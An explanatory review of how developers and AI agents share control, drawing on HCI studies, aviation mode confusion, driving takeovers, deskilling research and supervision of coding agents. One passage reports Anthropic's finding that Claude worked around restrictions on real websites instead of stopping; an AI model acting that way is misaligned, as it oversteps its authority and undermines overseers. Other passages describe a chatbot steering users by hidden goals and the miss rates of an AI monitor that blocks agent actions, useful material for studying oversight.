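One way to avoid guessing when the AI should step in is to let people decide in advance. Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* with 66 people playing Rush Hour, a puzzle in which players slide cars around a grid to let a red car out. A third got no help. Another third pressed a button when they wanted the AI to make some moves. The rest set a timer before each puzzle, choosing how long they would have to be idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would make. Every second cost a cent and every AI move five cents, and what was left of the budget counted towards a bonus.

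All three groups made similar progress, and the timer group used about as much help as the button group. The timer group rated the AI as more helpful (5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.1), but this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers adjusted for how often people had used help or for how far they had got with the puzzles. It was not significant without adjustment, or when they adjusted for the money left over. The evidence that people preferred timed help is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

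Inactivity was a better signal here than in Codellaborator. The typical pause before people pressed the help button was longer than 92% of the pauses between their other actions, which suggests that a long pause meant they were stuck. Time cost money in this game, so people had little reason to linger. Those in the timer group had also chosen the delay themselves, so it could not surprise them as it could a programmer using Codellaborator.

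Luo and colleagues varied who triggered the help but kept its content the same. The results suggest that people can accept an AI that acts unasked if they have set the terms. People in the timer group did not report feeling less in control, and several in the button group wanted the AI to step in when they were struggling. Everyone knew the rule, so the experiment does not show what happens when people are unsure of it. The AI was also a conventional search program that always found the shortest solution, which no coding agent does.

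### Preferences that change with the person and the phase

The same experiment shows why one setting would not suit everybody. Luo and colleagues asked the people who had received no help how they would have liked to get it. Ten of the 12 who planned their moves systematically preferred to ask for help, while 5 of the 9 who worked by trial and error preferred to get it after failed attempts.

A person's preference for whether the AI should act unasked also changes as the work goes on. In *Mixed-Initiative Context* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six people designed hardware products with a chatbot that suggested when to split a conversation into branches and when to return to the main one. One participant welcomed the suggestions while brainstorming but did not want new branches after choosing a direction. Another ignored them when confident and welcomed them when short of ideas. A third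 worried that a very active AI would influence their judgement, while a fourth was happy to let it handle everything.

Li and colleagues' system never carried out a suggestion without approval, so all six interviewees kept their authority. Some still felt that the choice between accepting and rejecting was too narrow. One wanted to put a suggestion aside for later, and another feared that people would end up only clicking "accept" and stop working things out for themselves. Six interviews are too few to show how common these views are. Li and colleagues did not vary how clearly people understood who was in control, so any effect of that understanding would have to be inferred.

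These results favour settings that change with the developer's current activity over a single level of initiative for the whole project. In the web shop, the agent could offer ideas freely while the developer plans the repair, hold anything that isn't urgent while they type, and report what it has noticed after a test run. An AI could also learn a user's habits, as LookOut did by continuing to track which messages led to appointments. Several of Li and colleagues' participants liked this idea, but one expected such learning to lag behind and would not have relied on it uncritically. Developers who cannot predict when an adaptive agent will act may also find it harder to work with than one that follows a crude but fixed rule.

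### Who steers a conversation

An AI can influence a task by choosing what to talk about next, even if it changes no files. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) studied this in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, in which 22 adults chatted for about a month with "Day", a companion chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. Before each session, a second AI model read the earlier conversations and wrote a profile of the user and a set of goals for Day. In some weeks Day pursued each subject in depth, and in others it switched subjects readily. Participants did not know about the goals or the strategies.

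Half of the participants reported that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mainly because it kept asking questions. One felt pushed and had no time to catch her breath. Another grew tired of getting a new topic every five answers. Four liked the initiative, and one of them found Day better than people at asking follow-up questions. Participants also took control back by answering questions with questions, changing the subject or ending the session. Twelve followed Day's suggestions, including one who went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had suggested it.

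At the end, the researchers showed each participant Day's goals, its strategy and its profile of them. This comes closer to varying how clear control was than anything in the studies of programming and puzzles, because the same people went from not knowing what was steering the conversation to knowing. All 22 saw their chats differently afterwards. Twelve wanted to be able to set limits, such as telling Day not to change the subject until they were ready. One concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". Another thought it didn't matter, since nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one, and a third would have preferred not to know.

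All participants received this information only after the last chat, so the study shows how the disclosure changed their view of what had happened, but not whether they would have steered better if they had known from the start. Yun and colleagues recommend making an AI's goals available to users who ask for them, which would suit both the curious participants and the one who preferred not to know.

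Someone who approves every step can also lose influence this way. If the web shop's agent ends each message by proposing the next job, and the developer keeps agreeing, the agent sets the project's direction. It never exceeds its authority, because the developer decides each time. A list of decisions would not reveal the problem unless it had a row for what to work on next.

### How far a request extends

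An agent can also act at the right time but do something outside its job. Its scope is what it believes it is allowed to do, and no request spells this out completely. If the developer asks for a repair to the login page, the agent might read the request too narrowly and fix the page for desktop computers but leave the same fault on phones, or read it too broadly and rewrite the payment page as well.

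The companies that make the models have written rules about this. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. It revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models must go beyond the specific instructions they receive. They should understand what people intend, so that they can use good judgement in situations the instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the order of authority. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, the companies that build products on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the work within both. A new part of the Spec covers how models should use earlier conversations, stored memories and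 other context to understand what someone wants.

OpenAI therefore gives an agent some freedom to interpret a request and relies on limiting side effects to keep that freedom safe. Before the revision, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explained that an agent with incomplete instructions should fill in the details itself while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. It also called for agreeing in advance on the scope of autonomy, including when the agent must pause for clarification or approval. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

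Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The standards it lists for a good professional include staying within the scope of what one has been asked and authorised to do. One of its examples fits the web shop. When Claude fixes one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. Anthropic recognises that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, so it wants Claude to look for ways to ask a question and keep working meanwhile, or to make choices that are clear and easy to reverse. It recommends special caution with destructive actions, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before one.

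Anthropic and OpenAI both want a model to serve the purpose behind a request, and both worry most about actions with lasting effects. Anthropic's bug example gives firmer guidance on the payment fault, which the agent should report and leave for the developer to decide. OpenAI's announcement puts more weight on judgement, so the agent would have to consider whether this developer would want the fault repaired in this project. Under both approaches, the agent should report the forgotten password promptly but not change it unasked, because that could lock other programs out of the shop.

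Judgement is hardest to specify for borderline cases, such as a small repair in a neighbouring file that the developer would probably welcome. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the revised Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

Written rules also describe what a company wants its models to do, and the models may act differently. In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes cases where Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A clearer request might not have prevented this, since Claude had already met a limit and got past it. The web shop therefore can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent out of the live database and should also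 withhold the password.

Horvitz's formula needs a similar limit, because it weighs benefits against drawbacks but doesn't include who has the right to decide. In the web shop, the developer decides whether to add a software library, so the agent has to ask even if it is 99% sure that the developer would agree and the expected benefit is large. The formula is useful for choosing when to offer help and for filling in details that a person has left to the agent, but the agent should not use it to settle decisions that the person has kept.

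### Too many questions and too few

A clarifying question takes the person's time and attention, but a wrong assumption may take much more, often later. *OmniScribble* (Trinh, To and Le, 2026) seeks a compromise between asking and assuming in a tool that animates drawings. The AI first works out which lines belong to which object, then how each object should move. It pauses after each step so the user can accept the result, correct it by hand or have the AI try again. A mistake in the first step would spoil the second, so the pauses come where an early correction saves the most work.

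Eight people made animations both by hand and with the AI, using the same editing tools. The typical participant finished in 71% less time with the AI, and ratings of control remained high. Participants fixed small faults themselves and had the AI redo proposals that missed the point. The study can't show that the AI's pauses preserved people's sense of control, because it didn't include a version that never paused. The tool also showed who was in charge at every stage, so the study didn't test whether knowing this made a difference.

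In OmniScribble, the designers decided where the AI would pause, but a coding agent usually has to work out for itself that information is missing. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from descriptions of real software problems. Agents received the full description, the vague one, or the vague one with a chance to question a simulated user who knew the details. Those that asked questions did much better than those that had to guess, but the models had trouble telling a vague description from a complete one.

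That experiment varied how much the agents knew about the task. It involved no people, so it could not measure anyone's understanding of their role. It probably also overstates the benefit of asking questions, because a simulated user never gets annoyed, misreads a question or becomes unavailable. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones tested, and they may be better at noticing missing information. The distinction between knowing how to ask and knowing when to ask still matters, because an instruction such as "ask if anything is unclear" doesn't help if the agent fails to notice that something is unclear.

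How often an agent should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong and how long a wrong guess would take to fix. For details that the developer has left to it, the agent should ask when the expected time lost by guessing, (1 − p)C, is greater than the time needed to answer the question, where p is the probability that the guess is right and C is the time needed to fix a wrong one. Suppose that answering takes half a minute. If the agent is 90% sure of a variable name, and a bad name takes half a minute to change, guessing loses 3 seconds on average, so the agent should choose the name without asking. If it is 99% sure that a table of customer records is unused, but restoring the table would take ten hours, guessing loses 6 minutes on average, so the agent should ask before deleting it.

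By this standard, Codellaborator's requests to confirm variable names were unnecessary. Unnecessary questions take time, and the developer may also stop reading them and miss the one about customer records. The section on workload covers the burden of notifications in general. If an agent never asks, its work seems to go well until someone discovers a mistaken assumption that shaped everything after it, and by then the developer may have to undo a day's changes. The developer can interrupt before that happens, as the section on supervision describes, but only if they notice the assumption.

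These two dangers conflict much less if the agent doesn't have to stop for each question. In the login repair, it could ask at the start what counts as repaired, and whether that includes the mobile site, since everything else depends on the answer. It could make the small choices itself and list them in its summary so the developer can reverse them. While waiting for a decision on a new library, it could work on the parts that don't use the library. It would stop completely only before an action it couldn't undo, such as deleting old accounts from the live shop.

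## Showing who is in control and handing it back

An agent that pauses to ask a question helps only if the developer knows it has paused. If the developer thinks the agent is still working, each waits for the other. This is a mild case of mode confusion, a false belief about what a system is doing or who is in control.

Mode confusion occurs when the system changes state, the person doesn't notice or later forgets, and they go on acting as if the old state still held. Suppose the web shop has a test copy full of invented customers. The developer points the agent at the live shop to look at a display fault, takes a phone call, and then asks it to delete all the customer accounts so that testing can start afresh. The request would have been sensible while the agent was working on the test copy, but if the agent simply carried it out now, it would delete the real customers.

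### Pilots who lost track of the automation

The idea goes back to simple devices such as word processors, where the same key could do different things in different modes. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, extended it to airliners. Early devices changed mode only when the user did something. A flight management system, which can fly an airliner from takeoff to landing, also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. Pilots who don't know the mode has changed can therefore make an error by doing nothing.

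Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737 from Los Angeles to San Francisco and included events designed to reveal what they knew about the automation. Fourteen had considerable experience flying the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. The autothrottle still controls engine power at that speed, and unless the pilot disconnects it, it will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back.

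Sixteen of the 20 left out that step. Three of them realised their mistake when the researchers asked about it directly, and two more were unsure and suggested holding the throttles back by hand as a precaution. Of the four who got it right at once, one knew the step only as standard procedure and could not say what it was for.

Few pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. Problems arose in unusual, urgent situations and in predicting what the system would do next. Only five pilots could name both indications that should appear during takeoff. Some entered a new target for the flight path but did not activate a mode that would follow it, and were surprised when the aircraft carried on as before. Sarter and Woods contrast this with talking to a human crew member, who would understand that a new target is also an instruction to go there.

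Researchers blame mode confusion on wrong ideas about how the modes work and on displays that make the current mode hard to see. In one airliner, the same window could show either a vertical speed of 2,500 feet a minute or a flight path angle of 2.5 degrees, and the two looked almost identical. Training might correct the wrong ideas, but a well-trained pilot can still misread a window like that.

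The study measured the pilots' awareness but did not vary it. All the pilots had the same displays, and the researchers chose questions they expected to be hard. The results are good evidence that experienced people lose track of automation, but they can't show which remedy would help.

### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall just short of the runway at San Francisco. Three passengers died and 49 people were seriously hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, describes the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

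The aircraft was too high on approach, so the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change" to bring it down faster. But the altitude set in the system was above the aircraft, so the aircraft began to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This made the autothrottle switch to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed. The pilot flying, the instructor beside him and a third pilot observing all missed the change.

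HOLD exists so that pilots can make a temporary adjustment to engine power by moving the levers. In older aircraft, they had to disengage the autothrottle first, as the NTSB investigator Roger Cox explains. On flight 214, an ordinary hand movement therefore gave the pilot control of the speed without his knowing it. He believed that the autothrottle was "always working", even in HOLD, according to UPI's *NTSB: Autopilot, autothrottle off at time of Asiana 214 crash* (2013).

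At 500 feet the speed had just fallen to 137 knots, the correct approach speed, so the crew briefly saw the number that a working autothrottle would have produced. But the levers were still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute when it needed about 700. Both signs should have led the crew to abandon the landing. They became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet. NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a presentation to the board, reports that the instructor called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added power. By then the aircraft could no longer climb away.

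A few small differences might have prevented the crash. The airline's procedures required the pilot to announce the mode he had selected, but he did not, and the instructor was probably busy with the wing flaps. The crew switched off their two flight directors, which display steering guidance, but never had both off at the same time. If they had, the autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots, though the 777's manuals did not mention this. The aircraft's automatic low-speed protection worked with the autothrottle off, but not with it in HOLD. If it had worked in HOLD, it would probably have added power 20 seconds before impact, Cox said in Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*.

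Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew's handling of the descent, their poor monitoring of speed and their late decision to abandon the landing, and it listed fatigue and weak supervision among the contributing factors. There is no comparison flight in which the crew knew about HOLD and everything else was the same, so the effect of that knowledge has to be inferred. The false belief is unusually well documented because the pilot survived and described it.

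NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2014) to the aviation regulator called for a review of how the 777 controls speed, more intuitive controls, and alerts that take account of the phase of flight. The board also asked the airline to reinforce its rule about calling out mode changes. A callout takes little effort and, like a display, makes a second person aware of the new mode.

### Sharing a file and returning to a long run

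When a developer and an agent edit the same file, either can work from an outdated version. For example, an agent might read the login file at 10:00. At 10:05, the developer shortens the login expiry time from 60 minutes to 15. At 10:10, the agent saves a version based on the 10:00 text and unintentionally restores the 60-minute limit. An editing tool can prevent this by refusing to save over a file that has changed since the agent last read it. Giving the agent its own copy also works, but someone must later combine the two versions and choose between conflicting changes.

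Long unattended runs cause a different kind of confusion, where the developer takes an accurate message to be about the wrong job. The developer leaves while the agent is repairing the login page. The agent finishes that, finds the fault on the payment page and starts repairing it. Two hours later, the developer returns to a message that all tests have passed, assumes it refers to the login repair and tells the agent to publish, so a half-finished payment repair goes live.

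Pilots of highly automated aircraft most often ask what the system is doing, why it is doing that and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods cite these questions from the researcher Earl Wiener and add a fourth: how the system got into its current mode. The displays a coding agent can offer match these questions fairly well. A label can show the agent's current action, a plan can show its next steps, and a change history can show how the work reached its current state.

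There is little evidence on how well such displays work. The test of Codellaborator's cursor and activity label, which show the current action, was inconclusive. At least two studies have tested displays of plans. In *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024), people could edit an agent's plan and take over individual steps. In a laboratory study with 16 researchers, this made the agent easier to steer than a chat interface did, and no harder to use. However, being able to change the plan gave people more control as well as more information. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. They easily trusted plans that looked plausible, even when they shouldn't have, so people can know what an agent intends to do and still misjudge whether it will work.

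In 1993, Sarter and Woods proposed a history display that would show what the automation had done and forecast what it would do, but they did not test one. Developers already have something close to the record of past actions, because version control software records every saved change to the code. That record is good for finding out who changed the expiry time. It is less useful to a developer who has been away for two hours, because it may list hundreds of changes without marking when the agent moved on to payments. A short note at each change of task, listing the decisions the agent made alone and anything it is waiting for, would probably help more.

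Sarter and Woods suggest signalling mode changes by sound or touch when the person is busy looking at something else. They also discuss designs that block an action until the person has resolved a problem, but warn that a system that can't tell what the person intends would have to question almost everything. In the web shop, the agent could block only deletions until the developer confirms them, and name the target in its question. Asking "Delete 4,000 accounts from the live shop?" would have corrected the developer's false belief while the deletion could still be stopped.

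### How long it takes to take over

A person may not be ready to take control even when a system clearly signals that it has handed control over. Researchers have studied this kind of handover most closely in cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies in which drivers had to resume control from automation. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from less than a second to almost 20 seconds.

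Drivers took longer to take back control if they were holding a phone or tablet, if another task had kept their eyes off the road, or if the warning was only visual. They were also slower in their first takeover of the experiment. Drivers took longer when the situation was less urgent too, so a short time can reflect pressure more than readiness. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), drivers under no time pressure took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

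These times measure when drivers start to steer, brake or switch off the automation. Understanding the traffic takes longer. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people 1- to 20-second animated clips of a three-lane road, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and judge their speeds. Placements improved with longer clips, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and speed judgements were still improving at 20 seconds.

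A driver can grab the wheel when a beep sounds because the movement is practised and requires no knowledge of the other cars. Finding those cars takes several looks in different directions, and judging their speed requires watching how their positions change. A driver who has taken over in 3 seconds may therefore be steering without knowing what is in the next lane. The participants in this experiment only watched a screen, so the times may differ on a real road, but the order of events should be much the same.

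Many cars now combine automatic steering and speed control but require the driver to supervise all the time, and they may give no warning before the driver has to act. In April 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed an investigation of crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. Its analysis of crashes up to August 2023 included 211 in which the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to respond. In another 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In these 111 crashes, as on flight 214, a normal movement of the controls ended the automation without the person intending it. The counts give no crash rate, and Tesla has since changed its warnings. Loss of attention while supervising, covered in the next section, probably explains many of the 211 crashes.

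A coding agent can usually stop before handing back control, which gives it an advantage over a car. If it leaves the files in a working state and waits, the developer can spend twenty minutes reading before deciding anything, much as Bainbridge's plant operators came in early to get a feel for the process. A handover is riskier when the agent has been running something that can't wait, such as a live online shop that is losing orders. It is then better for the developer to start reading before the agent gives up control.

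### Doctors who get used to help

Someone who takes back control also has to be able to do the work. NTSB concluded that the Asiana pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power if he had flown the 777 by hand more often in training. The airline's policy was to use automation as much as possible, and NTSB asked it for more manual flight in a *Safety Recommendation* (2014). The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes "deskilling", in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from "never-skilling", in which a novice never becomes good.

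*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found only one study with direct evidence that AI causes deskilling in medicine. In that study, published in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that detects these growths during the examination, but doctors still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after.

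The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of about a fifth. But the study did not randomize the examinations, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and season or other trends could have contributed to the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors kept getting worse or recovered.

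*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
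|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. The less experienced doctors did better with AI, but neither group showed a clear gain or loss of skill by the end.

In the Polish study, doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. It is also possible that the experienced Norwegian doctors never came to depend on the AI, since it did not help them find more. The evidence on the less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

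A study by Okumura and colleagues comes closer to contradicting the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues report that it found no decline in unaided detection after AI was introduced. But the study ran for three years, so doctors could have improved for other reasons, which would hide a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had trained with AI later performed better, but it was a retrospective study of only six doctors. The Polish drop is a good reason to keep measuring unaided performance, but it does not establish that AI generally makes doctors worse.

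### Learning to program with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with novices. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

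Programmers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The paper reports a slightly smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. This is a problem for handover, because a developer usually has to take over from an agent when something has broken. The programmers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is why they learned more.

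The AI did not save a statistically significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. But everyone with AI completed the second program, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

How people used the assistant seemed to affect their quiz scores a lot. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, and another four who kept asking it to find or check for errors averaged 24%. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in learning to begin with. Random assignment supports only the comparison between having AI and not having it.

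The trial also measured learning only once, straight after a task of about half an hour. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with agents, which require less thought from the user than chat does, but they did not test agents. In their early pilot studies, they also had trouble stopping people from using AI, as any employer might. On one recruitment platform, about a third of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and roughly a quarter still did after an explicit warning.

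*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a later study of 55 programming students, found a similar result. Students with AI scored 89% on their programs, compared with 69% for those without, but did worse on a quiz about the content. Immediately after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of code they had submitted, compared with 85% of the others. Recall is a crude measure, because students naturally remember less of what they did not type, and a developer can look up a line of code. Still, the result suggests that people who hand in an AI's work may know little about it.

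Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite in a larger trial on a different kind of task. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. They also wrote better essays without AI in the second session.

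The instructions may explain much of the difference. Contractor and Reyes told their students that the main task was to learn, and paid them for performance. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could, for a flat fee. Most of the students who used AI worked with it as a tutor, and only 9% mainly had it do the work. Those few handed in better essays at first, but their advantage was gone a week later. Writing an essay about gene editing also differs from learning to find errors in code, so both results could be right.

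Studies of people at work also have mixed results. Contractor and Reyes cite one in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the work that senior patent lawyers later did without it, but not the work of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts.

All of these studies of skill varied or compared access to AI, but none varied how clearly people knew who was in control. They matter for dividing control because a list of decisions can give a developer the right to take over a task they can no longer do. In the web shop, the developer who would have to repair the login page during an outage should sometimes repair it by hand at other times, and should find the fault themselves before asking the agent. A junior developer probably needs this practice more than a senior one, although the agent's help is more tempting for someone who can't yet do the job alone.

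## Supervising an AI at work: approval, monitoring and disengagement

A developer who can still repair the login page by hand also has to notice when the agent is repairing it badly. The developer can supervise the agent in three common ways: by approving each action before it happens, by approving a plan and leaving the agent to carry it out, or by watching the agent as it works.

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What they can stop | How attention fails |
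|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | One command or file change, before it happens | That action | Requests become routine, and the developer stops reading them |
| Approving a plan | The intended steps, before work starts | The whole approach, but not later departures from it | The developer assumes that the agent followed the plan |
| Letting the agent run while watching | A stream of actions, during or after the work | Only what has not happened yet | The developer looks away, or understands too late |

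Suppose the agent is about to delete a folder of data that keeps customers logged in. A permission request would show the command but not the reason. A plan might give the reason, "clear out old login data", without showing that the command also deletes current data. The activity log would show both, but the developer would read it only after every customer had been logged out.

### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

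The better a system is, the less a person gains from checking it. If a developer spends 20 seconds checking each action and one action in 200 is harmful, they will find one harmful action for every 67 minutes of checking. With an agent that takes one harmful action in 2,000, they will need about 11 hours. The second agent is safer, but few people will keep checking carefully for that long.

A system that behaves predictably can also make people less watchful, even if it is not very good. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while a program monitored four meters and corrected faults. Participants had to catch any faults the program missed. In each ten-minute block, the program missed either 2 or 7 of 16 faults. That number stayed the same across blocks for half the participants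 and alternated for the other half.

Participants with the changeable program were soon catching more than 80% of the faults their program missed, while those with the constant one caught far fewer throughout. Within the constant group, whether the program missed 2 faults or 7 made no significant difference, although with six people in each subgroup the study could easily have failed to detect a real one. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but did not catch up. Everyone knew they had to supervise, so role ambiguity cannot explain the result. They also had to do two other tasks by hand, much like a developer who writes code while an agent works in another window.

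People can also keep watching and still lose their understanding of what is happening. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The system's share of the work ranged from nothing to everything. When it failed, people who had been using automation took longer to decide than those who had worked unaided. They had noticed the basic facts about as well but understood less of what they meant. This loss of understanding was smaller when people had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris attributed it mainly to people passively receiving decisions instead of working them out.

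Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, then compared ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. In the task, 30 students removed moving coloured boxes from a screen. They removed the most boxes when they chose the strategy themselves and the computer helped carry it out, and fewer when the computer also helped devise strategies. This somewhat supports having the developer plan and the agent execute, although removing boxes is much simpler than repairing software. Both experiments varied how much control people had, but not how clearly they understood it.

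### Better AI and less effort

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job. They had to select candidates on mathematical ability alone, and he could score their decisions because the applications came from a survey that had tested people's mathematics. He randomly gave recruiters either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or practically 100% of the time. The AI was a conventional prediction program, and the instructions stated its accuracy. Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, with feedback, and only the other 32 counted.

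Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about 10 seconds more, and those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with none. Recruiters followed the weaker AI about 53% of the time and the better one about 74% of the time. The better AI did lead to less effort than the weaker one, but the image of falling asleep is slightly misleading, because the weaker AI made recruiters spend more time than they did without AI, while the better one left their time about the same.

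The claim that recruiters also made better decisions with the weaker AI has less support. On a 10-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, they scored about 0.2 points higher with the weaker AI, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that they made the right interview decision about equally often, 75.4% of the time with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI alone would have been right about 85% of the time, so recruiters lost accuracy by overruling it. Collins also notes that the instructions described the two AIs in different words, such as "very well" and "well", which could have caused some of the effect.

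The effort result still matters for supervision because a developer who checks an agent less will miss more of its mistakes. The accuracy result is a poor reason to choose a worse agent. Dell'Acqua varied whether recruiters had an AI and how accurate it was, but not how clear their role was.

### Approving each action

A permission request makes it clear who decides, since nothing happens until the person answers. Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

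People approve nearly all such requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an approval rate of 93% for Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%. These figures don't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. To find out whether people read the requests, somebody has to insert one they should refuse.

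Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command while supervising coding tasks. In each session, 1,053 paid testers worked in a test environment where one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

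Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. It blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant confirmations but notes that 11% still got through. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so a person would have been little use as a second check.

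The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects, so the 13.6% probably understates how often people catch dangerous commands in ordinary work. The decline over a session is less easily explained by these low stakes, although testers may also have grown careless because they wanted to finish the job. Anthropic did not compare clear control with unclear control. But the testers had explicit authority over each command and still approved most of the dangerous ones, so making it clear who decides is not enough for effective supervision.

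Many users have also removed parts of the approval system. In June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Among all command-line users, 43% had a rule that allowed any program in a language such as Python, and a Python program can delete files as easily as a direct command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A rule written months ago could therefore let the agent do something serious when the developer expects it to ask first.

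Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the person has to approve actions again. Anthropic graded real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users had also chosen their own mode, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

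### Approving a plan

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but 3% of its requests to carry out a single action. Plans arrive less often and contain choices that developers have opinions about, such as whether to repair or replace old login code. Some rejections may only mean that the developer wanted a small change, so the 39% figure is better evidence that developers pay attention to plans than that they avert danger by rejecting them.

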